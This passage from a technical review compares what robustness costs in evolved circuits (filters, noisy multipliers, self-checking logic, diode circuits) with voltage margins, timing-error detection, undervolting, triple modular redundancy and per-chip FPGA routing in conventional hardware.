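| Disconnection | none | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.14 |
| Disconnection | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Disconnection | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.23 |
| Disconnection | 0 and 2.0 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| Disconnection | 0 and a random level | 0.26 | 0.00 | 1.07 |

The ordinary filters reached their peak fitness of 0.30 when undamaged, and their fitness fell steeply as damage increased. A robust filter might peak at one of the damage levels sampled in its search, but its undamaged fitness can't exceed its peak because the scale includes zero damage. The loss of undamaged fitness is therefore at least the gap between the peaks. This gap is 0.12 for the filters that best tolerated shorts and 0.28 for those scored at disconnection levels of 0.5 and 1.5, which include the filters most tolerant of disconnections. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that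 their best disconnection-tolerant filter had an imperfect response even when intact.

This makes the low degradation figures less impressive. They measure how much a filter's response worsens relative to its own undamaged response, and a filter that starts out inaccurate has less accuracy to lose.

The filters from the search that scored disconnections at levels 0 and 2.0 were more accurate than the ordinary filters when intact but, on average, no better when damaged. They scored 0.37 undamaged, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary filters. Their total across all levels was also higher, at 1.20 compared with 1.14, but without the undamaged level the totals are almost equal, at 0.83 (1.20 − 0.37) and 0.84 (1.14 − 0.30). Since this search reached 0.37, the ordinary search had not found the best undamaged filter, and the other robust filters gave up even more accuracy when measured against 0.37.

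For shorts, the tradeoff was still worthwhile if damage is expected. In the search that scored filters at damage levels 0 and 2.0, the weighted error of an intact filter rose from about 3.3 to 5.6 volts, while the error at the worst damage level fell from more than 200 volts to about 50.

The equal component counts result partly from how Kim and colleagues set up the search. The limit of ten nodes doesn't fix the number of components, because several can join the same two nodes, but it does restrict how many filter stages can be chained, because each further stage needs a new node. Merging identical components also removes the simplest kind of spare. Kim and colleagues attribute the compact circuits to these two restrictions. With more nodes, a robust filter might have matched the ordinary filter's accuracy by using extra components.

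Searching for circuits that tolerate shorts also took more evaluations, between about 416,000 and 646,000, compared with 200,000 for the ordinary search. These searches abandoned a candidate as soon as one damaged version did too badly for the candidate to survive. Without that shortcut, these searches would have needed 2.1 to 3.5 million evaluations.

Thompson suggested in 1995 that the faults could evolve along with the circuits, so that the tests would keep finding weak points. Kim and colleagues used a version of this idea to choose which damage levels to sample. Every 500 generations, a second evolutionary search looked for the two levels that best predicted a filter's full robustness. With these levels, 1,000 generations matched the best result from 10,000 generations with fixed levels, although choosing the levels takes extra simulations.

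### Gates with random noise

In *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*, Miller and Hartmann simulated multiplexers that mixed their two data inputs in proportions set by the control input and added noise, so the outputs were not clean zeros and ones. The noise was *mr*, where *r* was a random number between −1 and 1 and *m* set the noise level for the whole circuit. The task was to multiply two 2-bit numbers. There are 16 possible pairs, each with a 4-bit answer, so a perfect circuit gets 64 bits right.

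Miller and Hartmann evolved about 500 circuits at each of six noise levels. They tested every candidate with 15 sets of random values and stopped a run when a circuit scored 64 in all of them. Reaching that point took an average of 2,000 generations without noise and more than 30,000 at *m* = 0.25. On 50 new sets of random values, the finished circuits scored slightly below 64 on average, so even this long search had not made them fully reliable.

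The circuits evolved with noise tended to have fewer gates, probably because each gate adds noise of its own. This doesn't show that robustness saved gates, because the search without noise stopped at the first perfect circuit and didn't select for small ones, so its circuits often had more gates than necessary. The smallest known multiplier made from ideal versions of these gates has seven.

In *Untidy Evolution*, Miller and Hartmann found that tolerance of noise did not clearly help small circuits survive broken gates. To obtain larger circuits, they rewarded size, up to the maximum of 30 gates, and accepted circuits that made some errors. They then broke gates by fixing their output at 1. As the number of faults rose, large circuits evolved with noise lost accuracy more gradually than equally large circuits evolved without it. The more tolerant circuits used about four times the minimum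 number of gates and did not multiply perfectly. Miller and Hartmann also included the faults in the fitness score, which produced stronger tolerance but took more computation.

Their last experiment gives an unusually direct measure of what robustness sacrifices. They fixed each gate's random value for a whole run instead of redrawing it, and rewarded small circuits. The noise then acted like the permanent differences between the cells of a real chip. When *m* was above 0.2, a few of the circuits needed only six gates. If seven really is the minimum for ideal gates, these six-gate circuits must fail without those differences, and a multiplier that also has to work with ideal gates needs one more gate, an increase of 17%.

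The quirks were very large, however. In Miller and Hartmann's published example, a gate's output could be wrong by up to 0.4, which is 40% of the gap between 0 and 1. The next gate in a digital chip would normally correct such an error, but these simulated gates passed it on. The result shows that device-specific effects can save components, but the size of the saving may not carry over to real chips.

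### Transistor arrays with stuck switches

In *Fault-Tolerant Evolvable Hardware Using Field-Programmable Transistor Arrays*, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2000) evolved an analogue multiplier in simulation and an XNOR gate on real chips. In both, switches connected the transistors, and a fault was a switch stuck open or closed. One search averaged each candidate's score over an intact circuit and several faulty versions. The other tested only intact circuits. If a fault then occurred, the researchers looked for a better circuit in the existing population and, if none was good enough, evolved further.

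Circuits evolved using a score that counted performance with faults did worse when intact. Averaged over all the conditions tested, they scored 1.4% below the other method for the multiplier and 9.5% below it for the XNOR gate. That method could choose a different circuit after each fault was known, while a single fault-tolerant circuit had to cope with every fault. The differences therefore include the benefit of replacing the circuit as well as the performance lost to fault tolerance.

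A search can make a circuit tolerate faults by giving up some of the possible switch settings, as it did with the XNOR gate. The score for this gate included three faults: one switch stuck closed and two stuck open. The best circuit already had the first switch closed and the other two open, so the faults changed nothing. When Keymeulen and colleagues forced switches into the opposite position, the circuit did worse.

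### Circuits that detect their own faults

A circuit may not need to survive a fault if it can report the fault in time for another system to take over. The usual way to detect faults is to build the circuit twice and compare the outputs. Garvie and Thompson used evolution to look for circuits that could check themselves with fewer extra gates in *Low Overhead Self-Checking Combinational and Sequential Circuits Designed by Evolution*. Garvie and Husbands (2019) developed this evolutionary method further in *Automatic Synthesis of Totally Self-Checking Circuits*.

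Garvie and Husbands required that, if any gate input or output is stuck at 0 or 1, the circuit never give a wrong answer without signalling an error. They also required every such fault to trigger the signal for at least one circuit input that occurs in normal use, so that faults can't build up unnoticed. Two extra outputs carry the signal by taking the same value when there is an error and different values otherwise.

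The search ranked candidates first by whether they computed the right function, then by how well they detected faults, and last by how few gates they used. Small size therefore mattered, unlike in the noisy multipliers, but never more than correctness.

If the original circuit has *g* gates and *q* outputs, duplicating it and comparing the outputs takes

$$g+6(q-1)$$

extra gates. For one standard test circuit, with 18 gates and 10 outputs, that is 18 + 54 = 72. The smallest evolved solution needed 8. Across 12 test circuits, the evolved checking logic averaged 23% of the size of duplication. For the earlier methods in the comparison, the average was 69%.

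The saving comes from combining the circuit with its checker, which designers usually keep separate. Many gates in the evolved circuits help to compute the answer and also carry errors towards the error outputs. In a version of the 18-gate circuit that Garvie and Husbands analysed in detail, one of the ten answers also serves as one of the two error outputs. The circuits use only ordinary logic without feedback, so they should be portable.

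Duplication with this kind of comparison can take several times as much hardware as the original circuit, so checking that took only 23% as much as duplication still added 63% more gates on average. The increase was 83% when Garvie and Husbands left the original logic unchanged. These counts exclude wiring.

The percentages depend strongly on what the circuits are compared with. In their earlier work, Garvie and Thompson reported an average of 42% of duplication, but they used a simpler comparator that brought duplication of the same 18-gate circuit to only 37 gates. Part of the later improvement therefore comes from using a larger baseline. Against the 37-gate baseline, the 8-gate solution would be 22% of duplication instead of 11%. The later circuits do meet a stricter standard, since they also detect faults in the checking logic, which the simpler comparator does not guarantee.

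Sharing gates can slow a circuit down. In the version that Garvie and Husbands analysed, the longest path grew from three gates to five. Garvie and Thompson noted that many of their circuits were no slower than the originals, and suggested adding delay to the score where speed matters.

The searches took from a few hours on one processor to two weeks on 150 processors. Longer runs produced smaller solutions, so extra computing can reduce the number of gates. However, the largest original circuit had only 64 gates, and the effort rises exponentially with the size of the problem.

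### Analogue circuits that survive a broken diode

In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Failure-Resilient Analog Circuits*, Rojec and colleagues (2022) evolved circuits of resistors and diodes whose output voltage approximates the square root or natural logarithm of the input. They treated accuracy and tolerance of failures as separate objectives. Each circuit had to keep working if any one diode failed, either by blocking all current or by short-circuiting.

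The search first added the errors of the intact and damaged circuits into one score, but it often got stuck. It then used three objectives: the intact circuit's error, the summed error over all cases, and the spread of the errors. As in Hilder's work on logic gates, this gives designers a set of trade-offs to choose from, called a Pareto front.

The summed error can make a fragile circuit look robust. Suppose a circuit has one vital diode and four that do nothing. Damaging the idle diodes has no effect, so the circuit passes eight of its ten failure tests perfectly. Rojec and colleagues countered this by penalising circuits for diodes that didn't respond to the input. Their search therefore favoured circuits that used more of the available parts, so its component counts are not minimums.

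The evolved square-root circuit has 10 diodes and the logarithm circuit has 11, while conventional designs use three. A designer could protect a conventional circuit by replacing each diode with two parallel branches of two diodes in series. If one diode shorts, its partner in the same branch still works, and if one blocks, current takes the other branch. This would require 12 diodes, so the evolved circuits use one or two fewer than a conventional design protected this way, but seven or eight more than an unprotected one.

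Rojec and colleagues picked one circuit from each front for closer study. With one diode damaged, the square-root circuit's average error was at least ten times its intact error, while the logarithm circuit's error rose by at most about half. The logarithm circuit's error changed less partly because the circuit was less accurate to begin with, especially for inputs below 2 volts. At least part of that inaccuracy comes from the type of parts used rather than from tolerance to damage, because a circuit made only of such passive parts can't produce the steep start of a logarithm. The intact square-root circuit had a constant error of 0.2 volts, which the researchers say a simple correction could remove.

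The two runs took 95 and 43 hours. Rojec and colleagues built the square-root circuit and damaged each diode in turn by removing it or bridging it with a wire. The tolerances of the resistors could explain the differences between the measurements and the simulation.

### What each group paid with

| Study | Requirement | Components | Performance when intact | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Survive one partly damaged component | About 9 or 10 with or without tolerance, with at most ten nodes | Peak fitness usually 0.02 to 0.18, against 0.30 | 2 to 3 times as many evaluations |
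| Miller and Hartmann | Work with noise in every gate | Fewer gates, but the noise-free search did not reward small circuits | Not measured separately from noise | At least 15 times as many generations |
| Keymeulen and colleagues | Survive stuck switches | Same transistor array | Lower | 1.25 to 2.3 times as many evaluations as repair after each fault |
| Garvie and Husbands | Detect any single stuck gate input or output | 63% more gates on average | Correct, but slower in at least one circuit | Up to two weeks on 150 processors |
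| Rojec and colleagues | Survive one broken diode | 10 or 11 diodes, against 3 | Constant 0.2-volt error in one circuit | 43 and 95 hours |

Making evolved circuits robust tends to worsen whatever property the experimenters left free to vary. Kim and colleagues limited the size of their filters, and the filters became less accurate. Garvie and Husbands required correct answers, so their circuits grew. Miller and Hartmann required near-perfect answers from noisy gates and needed a much longer search.

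Evolution reduced the hardware needed for fault detection well below what duplication requires, using ordinary digital logic. The saving that depended on the quirks of particular gates was one gate in seven, in a simulation that made those quirks very large.

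## What safety margins and redundancy cost in ordinary chips

Evolved circuits are too few and too small to show the overhead of robustness at scale. Ordinary chips provide better figures because engineers have measured how much power they save by removing a safety margin and how much hardware spare copies of a circuit require.

### How the worst case sets the clock

Engineers call the slowest path between two flip-flops the critical path, and it limits the clock rate of the whole chip:

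$$f_{max}=\frac{1}{t_{crit}(V)}$$

Here *t*<sub>crit</sub>(*V*) is the delay of the critical path at supply voltage *V*. A manufacturer publishes one clock rate for millions of chips, so it can't use the delay of a typical chip. Engineers instead use the delay of the slowest silicon they intend to sell, at the temperature where it is slowest and during a voltage dip, which happens briefly when a chip suddenly draws more current. That delay sets the clock rate for every chip, including the fast ones.

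Bull, Das and colleagues (2011), in *A Power-Efficient 32 bit ARM Processor Using Timing-Error Detection and Correction*, report a calculated speed limit of 724 MHz for a processor design, assuming slow silicon at 125 °C and a supply 10% below the nominal 1 volt. A typical chip of the same design, running an ordinary program at 1 volt, made its first timing error at 1.1 GHz. Running that chip at 724 MHz would give up about a third of its speed.

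The margin also has to cover ageing, interference between neighbouring wires, an unsteady clock, and errors in the design software and test equipment. These problems rarely all peak at once, but designers can't rule that out.

### How a voltage margin increases power

A higher supply voltage shortens gate delays, so engineers can also provide the margin in volts and keep the faster clock. Juffinger, Kalinin and colleagues (2024), in *SUIT*, give the usual formula for the power a chip uses in switching:

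$$P_{dyn}=C\,V^2 f$$

*C* is the capacitance that the chip charges and discharges, and *f* is the clock rate. Suppose a chip works correctly at 1 GHz and 1.00 volt, and an engineer sets the supply to 1.10 volts to be safe. This 10% voltage margin raises power by 21% (1.10² = 1.21) for the same work. If the engineer instead stays at 1.00 volt and slows the clock by 10%, power falls by 10% and the switching energy per task is unchanged, but each task takes 11% longer.

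The chips that Bull and colleagues tested at 1 GHz follow this pattern. The slowest chip needed 1.17 volts to run the harshest test program, and a further 3% margin for temperature and safety raised the setting for all chips to 1.2 volts. A typical chip running an ordinary program needed only 0.96 volts. The formula predicts that the lower voltage would save 1 − (0.96/1.2)² = 36% of the power. The measured saving was larger, at 43% (from 71 to 40.5 milliwatts), because a lower voltage also reduces leakage, the current that flows when nothing is switching.

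The same typical chip needed 1.07 volts for the harshest program. So about 0.10 volts of its 0.24-volt margin, less than half, covered the difference between this chip and the slowest one. Another 0.11 volts covered the difference between an ordinary program and the harshest, and the remaining 0.03 volts were for temperature and safety.

### Processors that detect late signals

Bull and colleagues could run their chips so close to failure because the processor used Razor, a technique for catching signals that arrive late. The voltage goes down until a few errors appear, and the processor repairs them. In an early version, each flip-flop at risk has a second storage cell that samples the same signal half a clock cycle later. If the two values differ, the first one was taken too soon. In *A Self Tuning Dynamic Voltage Scaled Processor* (2006), only 207 of the 2,388 flip-flops needed this protection.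 At a target error rate of 0.1%, that processor ran 120 millivolts below the voltage where it first failed and used 44% less energy than with worst-case margins.

The later ARM processor has detectors at 550 points. When one detects a late signal, the processor discards its unfinished instructions and repeats them at half the clock rate. Bull and colleagues tested 87 chips, and the highest power used by any of them fell 52%, from 100 milliwatts at full margin to 48. Both measurements included the Razor circuits, which in simulation added 9.4% to the power and 6.9% to the area. A processor without them would have used about 91 milliwatts at full margin, so the net saving is nearer 47%. The factory had also made some batches deliberately fast or slow, so these chips probably varied more than ordinary production chips would.

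Raising the clock speed far beyond the point where errors first appear isn't worthwhile. On the typical chip, four detectors caught late signals at 1.1 GHz and 122 did at 1.2 GHz, and the time spent repeating work soon cancelled the gain from the faster clock. Results remained correct up to 1.6 GHz, above which the repair itself failed.

Razor cut this chip's power from 71 to 40.5 milliwatts. Setting the voltage for the individual chip, while still allowing for the most demanding program, would have cut it only to 58.7. Most of the saving therefore came from not always keeping the voltage high enough for that program.

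IBM tried a less drastic method on its POWER7 server processor. *Active Management of Timing Guardband to Save Energy in POWER7* (Lefurgy, Drake and colleagues, 2011) describes sensors that send a pulse down a chain of gates every clock cycle and record how far it gets. If the pulse falls short, the clock slows by up to 7% within about five nanoseconds, before any real signal arrives late. This speed matters because a sudden load can pull the voltage down in 50 nanoseconds, while the voltage regulator takes microseconds to respond. A separate controller checks the average clock rate every 32 milliseconds and lowers the voltage when there is time to spare.

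On standard benchmarks, the processors ran at 137 to 152 millivolts below their usual voltage setting. The processors and their memory buffers used 24% less power, with no loss of performance. In a stress test with the fast clock control switched off, the processor failed when the voltage was reduced by 206 millivolts. With the control on, it kept working at a reduction of 312.5 millivolts, but ran more slowly.

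The 24% saving is smaller than Razor's partly because IBM already set a separate voltage for each processor, so the starting point included little margin for differences between chips. The sensors and clock changes took up only 0.2% of each core's area.

### FPGAs and memory below their rated voltage

Other researchers have lowered the voltage on standard hardware to find out where it fails. *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs* (Salami, Onural and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on three identical boards running five image classifiers. The rated supply was 0.85 volts, and the classifiers lost no accuracy down to an average of 0.57 volts.

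*Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2025) describes a similar test of an FPGA that multiplies matrices for radio receivers with many antennas. In *VeSGA* (2026), an FPGA that classifies graphs gave the same results for all 7,538 test graphs at 0.65 volts as at its rated 0.85 volts. *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (2021) reports that the memory's voltage can be safely reduced by 19%.

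| Hardware | Rated voltage | Reduced voltage | Saving predicted by V² | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA, image classifiers | 0.85 V | 0.57 V | 55% | 62% of power per operation |
| FPGA, graph classifier | 0.85 V | 0.65 V | 42% | about 50% of dynamic energy |
| FPGA, matrix multiplier | 1.0 V | 0.807 V (first failure) | 35% | 36% of power |
| High-bandwidth memory | nominal | 19% lower | 34% | 33% of power |

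The simple formula predicts the savings fairly well. Processors and graphics chips seem to have smaller voltage margins than FPGAs. *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories* (2019) reports margins of 39% of the rated voltage for FPGA memory, 20% for graphics processors and 12% for ordinary processors.

Chips fail soon after the voltage drops below the safe level. The image classifiers were no more accurate than chance at 0.54 volts, 0.03 volts below the last safe setting, and the boards stopped responding soon afterwards. In FPGA memory, the number of faults rises exponentially as the voltage falls, reaching 652 per million bits in one FPGA model just before it stops working. Graphics processors also go abruptly from reliable operation to frequent errors, according to *Faults That Fortify* (2026).

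Some applications can tolerate a few errors. Flipping one bit in a thousand at random changed the graph classifier's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, but the logic that controls the sequence of operations could not tolerate such errors. *VolTune* (2026) summarises work in which error-correcting codes repaired over 90% of memory faults.

Salami and colleagues gained another 43% in operations per second per watt by operating in this narrow band, but lost accuracy. When they slowed the clock enough to prevent errors, the gain was 25%. Both gains are small compared with the factor of 2.6 they had already achieved without errors.

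The lowest safe voltage differed by 0.031 volts between the three boards, only about a ninth of the average margin of 0.28 volts. But three boards are a small sample, and the researchers could vary the temperature only between 34 and 52 °C. A product has to work for years over a much wider temperature range.

### What the margin is for

These savings don't prove that most of the margin is waste. Juffinger and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to run chips at lower voltages for not explicitly protecting the margins for ageing and temperature. Modern transistors slow down by about 15% over ten years above 100 °C. The researchers estimate that ageing takes up about 12% of the supply voltage on current processors, and temperature another 3.5%.

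The estimate for ageing alone is as large as the entire 12% margin measured on ordinary processors, though the match may be a coincidence because the figures come from different processors. But a processor that runs without errors with no margin in its first year could still fail in its eighth. The ageing allowance is probably too large for many users, since few chips run that hot for that long. After about seven years, the FPGAs used in the particle accelerator near Hamburg were only 3 to 5% slower than unused spares.

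Juffinger and colleagues therefore looked for savings that leave most of the ageing margin in place. Different instructions fail at different voltages, which vary by as much as 0.15 volts on one processor. In their design, the processor runs at a low voltage with the most sensitive instructions disabled. When a program needs one of these, the operating system either raises the voltage temporarily or does the calculation another way. This happens on average once in five billion instructions. Integer multiplication is also sensitive but much too common to disable, so the design gives it one extra clock cycle, which slows benchmark programs by 0.03% on average.

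The design needs changes to the processor that no manufacturer has made, so its evaluation combined measurements with simulation. Efficiency rose by 20.8% and performance fell by 3.79%, while the processor used at most a fifth of the ageing margin. The 20.8% gain is probably a better estimate of the avoidable waste in a processor than the larger savings measured on new chips in a laboratory.

Margins also guard against problems that testing can't rule out. Lefurgy and colleagues ran POWER7 for days with essentially no margin and saw no failures, yet they suggested that a commercial product keep about half the usual margin. A manufacturer can't be sure that its sensors are accurate, or that no other program will stress the chip more than its harshest test program does. Keeping half the margin still saved 20% of the power.

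Enough margin also makes a chip easier to verify, because the designers of each part can assume that signals arrive on time. Razor changes the critical paths, and Lefurgy and colleagues expected this to require a larger team or much more checking. Security also depends on the margin. Attackers have used software to lower a processor's voltage until it made errors, then used those errors to break into its protected areas.

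In mass production, using one voltage setting for all chips avoids having to measure each one. *Data-Efficient Prediction of Minimum Operating Voltage via Inter- and Intra-Wafer Variation Alignment* (2024) cites a study of 7-nanometre chips in which a uniform setting used at least 16% more energy. The alternative is to measure each chip's minimum voltage or predict it from other tests.

A smaller margin can also mean discarding chips. Bull and colleagues tested 87 chips. With the supply limited to 1.1 volts to prevent early wear, only 36 could guarantee 1 GHz without Razor and stay within 65 milliwatts. Forty-four were too slow. Lowering the guaranteed rate by 11%, to 890 MHz, would have made even the slowest chips fast enough.

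### Three copies and a vote

Extra voltage doesn't help when radiation changes a bit in an FPGA's configuration memory, because the circuit can then stay wrong until something rewrites the memory. The standard protection is triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of the circuit run side by side and voters pass on the majority value. If each copy fails independently with probability *p* and the voters never fail, the chance of a wrong majority is

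$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3$$

For *p* = 1%, this is about 0.03%. The chip has to keep repairing its configuration memory because a second damaged copy would make the vote fail.

Wilson, Wirthlin and Baker, in *Neutron Radiation Testing of RISC-V TMR Soft Processors on SRAM-based FPGAs*, measured how well this works for five small processors built from FPGA logic. They put each one in a neutron beam with and without triplication:

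| Processor | Look-up tables | Maximum clock rate | Estimated dynamic power | Failure rate under neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroBlaze | 4.8 times | 21% lower | 5.6 times | 39 times lower |
| PicoRV32 | 4.3 times | 6% lower | 3.3 times | 30 times lower |
| Taiga | 4.4 times | 9% lower | 5.6 times | 20 times lower |
| VexRiscv | 4.2 times | 7% lower | 4.6 times | 25 times lower |
| NOEL-V | 4.1 times | 19% lower | 3.3 times | 76 times lower |

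The logic more than triples because the voters also need look-up tables, and the clock slows because signals have to pass through the voters. The best result, for NOEL-V, is based on only four failures of the protected version. The power figures are estimates from the FPGA maker's software, but they agree with the three- to sevenfold increase reported in *Evaluation of power costs in applying TMR to FPGA designs*, which checked its estimates against measurements.

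Tolerating faults therefore takes much more power than tolerating variation. Removing the whole safety margin from a processor or an FPGA might save between a quarter and two-thirds of its power, whereas running three copies of a circuit takes at least three times the power of one.

### Protecting only part of a circuit

Engineers can choose to triplicate only the most vulnerable parts of a circuit, but the choice of parts matters a lot. Keller and Wirthlin (2021), in *Partial TMR for Improving the Soft Error Reliability of SRAM-Based FPGA Designs*, tested 25 versions of one small circuit in a neutron beam. Full triplication removed about 99% of output errors. Leaving about 7% of the components untriplicated (the input and output connections and some comparison logic) reduced this to 85%, so roughly fifteen times as many errors got through.

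Triplicating only the flip-flops increased errors by about 50%. Wherever a protected part feeds an unprotected one, a voter has to merge three signals into one, and the voter itself is unprotected. Triplicating randomly chosen components mostly had little effect for the same reason. Clusters of closely connected logic worked better because they need few voters. Triplicating one cluster with 12% of the components removed 21% of the errors.

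A more recent design does better by protecting the parts of a processor where timing is most fragile. In *Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026), selective triplication added 58% to the processor's area and 22% to its power, while full triplication would add about 180% to the area. The reliability gain was 0.82 for the selective version and 0.93 for the full one. If this score is the fraction of failures avoided, the selective version still fails about two and a half times as often. Selective duplication added only 23% to the area and 9% to the power, with a gain of 0.55, but two copies can only reveal an error, not show which copy is correct.

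Redundancy does not slow a chip if the part it is added to has enough spare time to absorb the delay. *Assessing Triple Modular Redundancy for Wide-Link, Low-Latency NoC Routers* (2026) examines routers that carry data between the parts of a chip. Triplicating a router makes it slower, but the complete system still met its 1 GHz target with slow silicon at 125 °C because the critical path was in the processor core. The router is a small part of the system, so triplicating it added little to the total area and power.

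### What the clock costs

Thompson argued for unconstrained evolution on the grounds that design rules waste silicon, and the common clock is the best known of those rules. The network that carries the clock signal switches on every tick, even when the data doesn't change, and uses 25 to 40% of the dynamic power of a complex chip, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Another Tool In The Bag*. The *Low Power Methodology Manual* puts it at more than half of all power in many designs. Designers reduce this power use by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip.

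The clock is also a single point of failure. In *Improving Fault Tolerance*, Wilson, Baker and colleagues (2024) triplicated the clock of an already triplicated processor and improved the placement of its voters and input flip-flops. Together, these changes made the average time between failures 1.54 times longer.

In a self-timed circuit, each stage signals to the next when its result is ready, so there is no clock to distribute. The circuit speeds up on a fast chip and slows down on a hot one without any adjustment, but it has to detect when each result is ready. One method uses two wires for every bit, which takes up much of the area and power that removing the clock saves. Another adds a delay slightly longer than the logic's own, and that delay needs a safety margin.

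A self-timed circuit may also gain little speed by not waiting for the slowest path, because designers balance the stages of a fast processor so that many paths take nearly the same time. In the ARM processor with Razor, over a hundred more detectors caught late signals once the clock ran 9% faster than at the first error. The processor lacked the many fast paths that a self-timed circuit could exploit. A self-timed circuit could still avoid the margin between the official 724 MHz and the real 1.1 GHz, but Razor recovers most of that with a clock.

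These figures set a rough limit on what evolution could save by avoiding clocks and margins. On the typical ARM chip, removing the margin cut power to 57% of its original level. If the clock used half of what remained and a circuit needed nothing in its place, power would fall by a factor of about 3.5. An engineer who made up for the lost speed by adding parallel hardware would need about 50% more silicon. Both figures are far below the ten- to hundredfold saving in cells that Thompson estimated for the tone discriminator. A saving that large would have to come from computing in a different way, for example by using the analogue behaviour of the cells. On an FPGA, avoiding the clock doesn't free the area used by the clock network, because the manufacturer has already built it into the chip.

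## Fitting each design to its own device

A circuit needs to tolerate differences between chips only if the same design has to run on all of them. A manufacturer could instead give each chip its own version, as engineers have done by using genetic algorithms to tune individual analogue chips after manufacture. The design then no longer has to sacrifice anything to tolerate those differences, but someone has to produce and check every version. The best figures on this tradeoff come from FPGAs, because their owners can choose after manufacture which parts of the chip to use.

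### Routing by measured delays

Software called a router decides which wires and switches on an FPGA carry each signal. It normally assumes that all wires of one type are equally fast, and every chip receives the same configuration. Mehta (2013), in *An Ultra-Low-Energy, Variation-Tolerant FPGA Architecture Using Component-Specific Mapping*, gave the router each chip's own delays. The router could then use fast wires on the critical path and slow ones where there was time to spare, and avoid wires that didn't work.

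Mehta illustrates this with two signals, A and B, that must both arrive within 20 nanoseconds. A passes through two wire segments and B through one. The transistors driving the four available segments have thresholds of 0.50, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 volts, and a lower threshold makes a segment faster. An ordinary router doesn't use these measurements and may send A through the two slowest segments. At a supply of 0.55 volts, A takes 15 + 5 = 20 nanoseconds, while B uses the fastest segment and takes 2. A router with the measurements gives A the two fastest segments and B the 0.40-volt one. Both signals then take 20 nanoseconds at a supply of 0.40 volts, which reduces switching energy by a factor of (0.55/0.40)² ≈ 1.9.

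To test the idea on larger designs, Mehta simulated 20 standard benchmark circuits on FPGAs with 22-nanometre transistors whose thresholds varied at random. For each circuit he generated 50 virtual chips and compared one route shared by all 50 with a separate route for each. He discarded the worst five chips in each case and found the voltage that minimised energy per operation. Separate routes reduced the minimum energy by a factor of 1.72. The factor rose to 2.66 when he also adapted the FPGA to the method, for example by adding spare pins to the logic blocks and cutting power to unused switches. An earlier simulation study, *Limit Study of Energy & Delay Benefits of Component-Specific Routing* by Mehta, Rubin and DeHon (2012), found factors of 1.42 to 1.98.

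These savings depend on running at very low voltages, where small differences in threshold voltage cause large differences in delay. In one benchmark, the shared route no longer worked on enough chips below 0.35 volts, while the separate routes used the least energy at 0.25 volts. At high voltages, variation increased that circuit's delay by less than 2%, and above 2 GHz separate routing saved almost nothing.

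Researchers who aimed for speed instead of low energy found smaller gains. *Variation-aware and adaptive timing optimisation methods in field programmable gate arrays* (2013), a thesis from Imperial College London, reports that fully optimising each chip improved timing by 19%, while a method that ran about 20 times faster improved it by 13%. In *Mitigation of process variation effect in FPGAs with partial rerouting method* (2014), Guan, Wong and colleagues rerouted only the paths that limited the clock or nearly did so, and gained about 6.3%.

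Mehta also tested a router that was given only a list of broken parts and used the nominal delay for all the others. It still reduced energy by a factor of 2.04, compared with 2.66 for the router with full measurements. Most of the saving therefore came from avoiding parts that fail at low voltage, and much less came from exploiting unusually fast ones.

### How much of the saving needs a separate design

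A chip can have its own voltage and clock rate even if it shares its configuration with every other chip. Rubin (2018), in *Choose-Your-Own Adventure*, separated the two kinds of fitting by simulating the same 20 benchmarks on 500 virtual chips:

| What differs from chip to chip | Mean energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.98 pJ |
| Voltage and clock rate | 1.53 pJ |
| The same, plus a choice among stored alternative routes | 1.14 pJ |
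| The same, plus a complete route based on measured delays | 0.77 pJ |
| Ideal chips with no variation | 0.38 pJ |

Adjusting the voltage and clock, without changing the configuration, produced about two-thirds of the saving from full fitting (1.45 of 2.21 picojoules). Comparing a fully fitted chip with a conventional one therefore overestimates the benefit of a separate design by a factor of almost three.

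Using a separate route for each chip then halved the remaining energy, from 1.53 to 0.77 picojoules. This is the closest measurement of how much it helps to know device-specific effects, and it treats each of the 500 chips in turn as the nominal one, as a fair measurement of what robustness sacrifices should. It may overstate the benefit somewhat, because the shared route was the router's best for an ideal chip. A route chosen for its performance across many imperfect chips might have come closer to the separate ones.

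As the last row of the table shows, chips with no variation would use half the energy of the best-fitted real ones. Variation between chips therefore increases energy use, and fitting only partly offsets the increase. Miller and Hartmann's six-gate multipliers, by contrast, benefited from the quirks of their gates.

Rubin's own method, the third row, avoids measuring the whole chip. The design software stores up to 64 alternative paths for each connection. When the FPGA loads its configuration, it tests each connection and replaces any that is broken or too slow. This captured about half the benefit of separate routing. According to Mehta, in earlier tests with defective chips, the method made the configuration file 2 to 50 times larger and loading 2 to 100 times slower.

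### Measuring real chips

The energy figures above all come from simulation, but the variation they rely on is real. Gojman and DeHon (2014), in *GROK-INT*, measured it on 17 FPGAs of the same model, made in a 65-nanometre process. They sent a signal from one flip-flop to another and raised the clock rate until the signal arrived too late half the time, which gave the delay of the whole path. A signal must pass through other parts to reach any wire, so no test can isolate a single wire, and they instead measured pairs of paths that differed in only a few parts and subtracted one delay from the other.

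Delays through nominally identical wire segments on a single chip differed by more than 100 picoseconds. Sometimes the faster of two segments on one chip was the slower on another, so no shared route could suit both chips. Guan and Wong's group also measured delay maps on 100 FPGAs for *A variation-adaptive retiming method exploiting reconfigurability*, but they used software to calculate the effect of adapting circuits to these maps.

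Gojman and DeHon needed nearly a million path measurements to cover 160 logic blocks. Even after packing many measurements into each configuration, they had to load 230,231 configurations. Rubin puts the time to characterise one chip this way at days or weeks. The router then has to run again for every chip, and laying out a design often takes hours or days. The owner can still reuse the measurements for each new design on the same chip.

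Measurements also go out of date. Giesen, Gojman and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Online Self-Monitoring Introspection Circuitry for Timing Repair by Incremental Partial-Reconfiguration*, point out that a route fitted to one chip still needs safety margins for ageing, heat and dips in the supply voltage, all of which Mehta's simulations left out.

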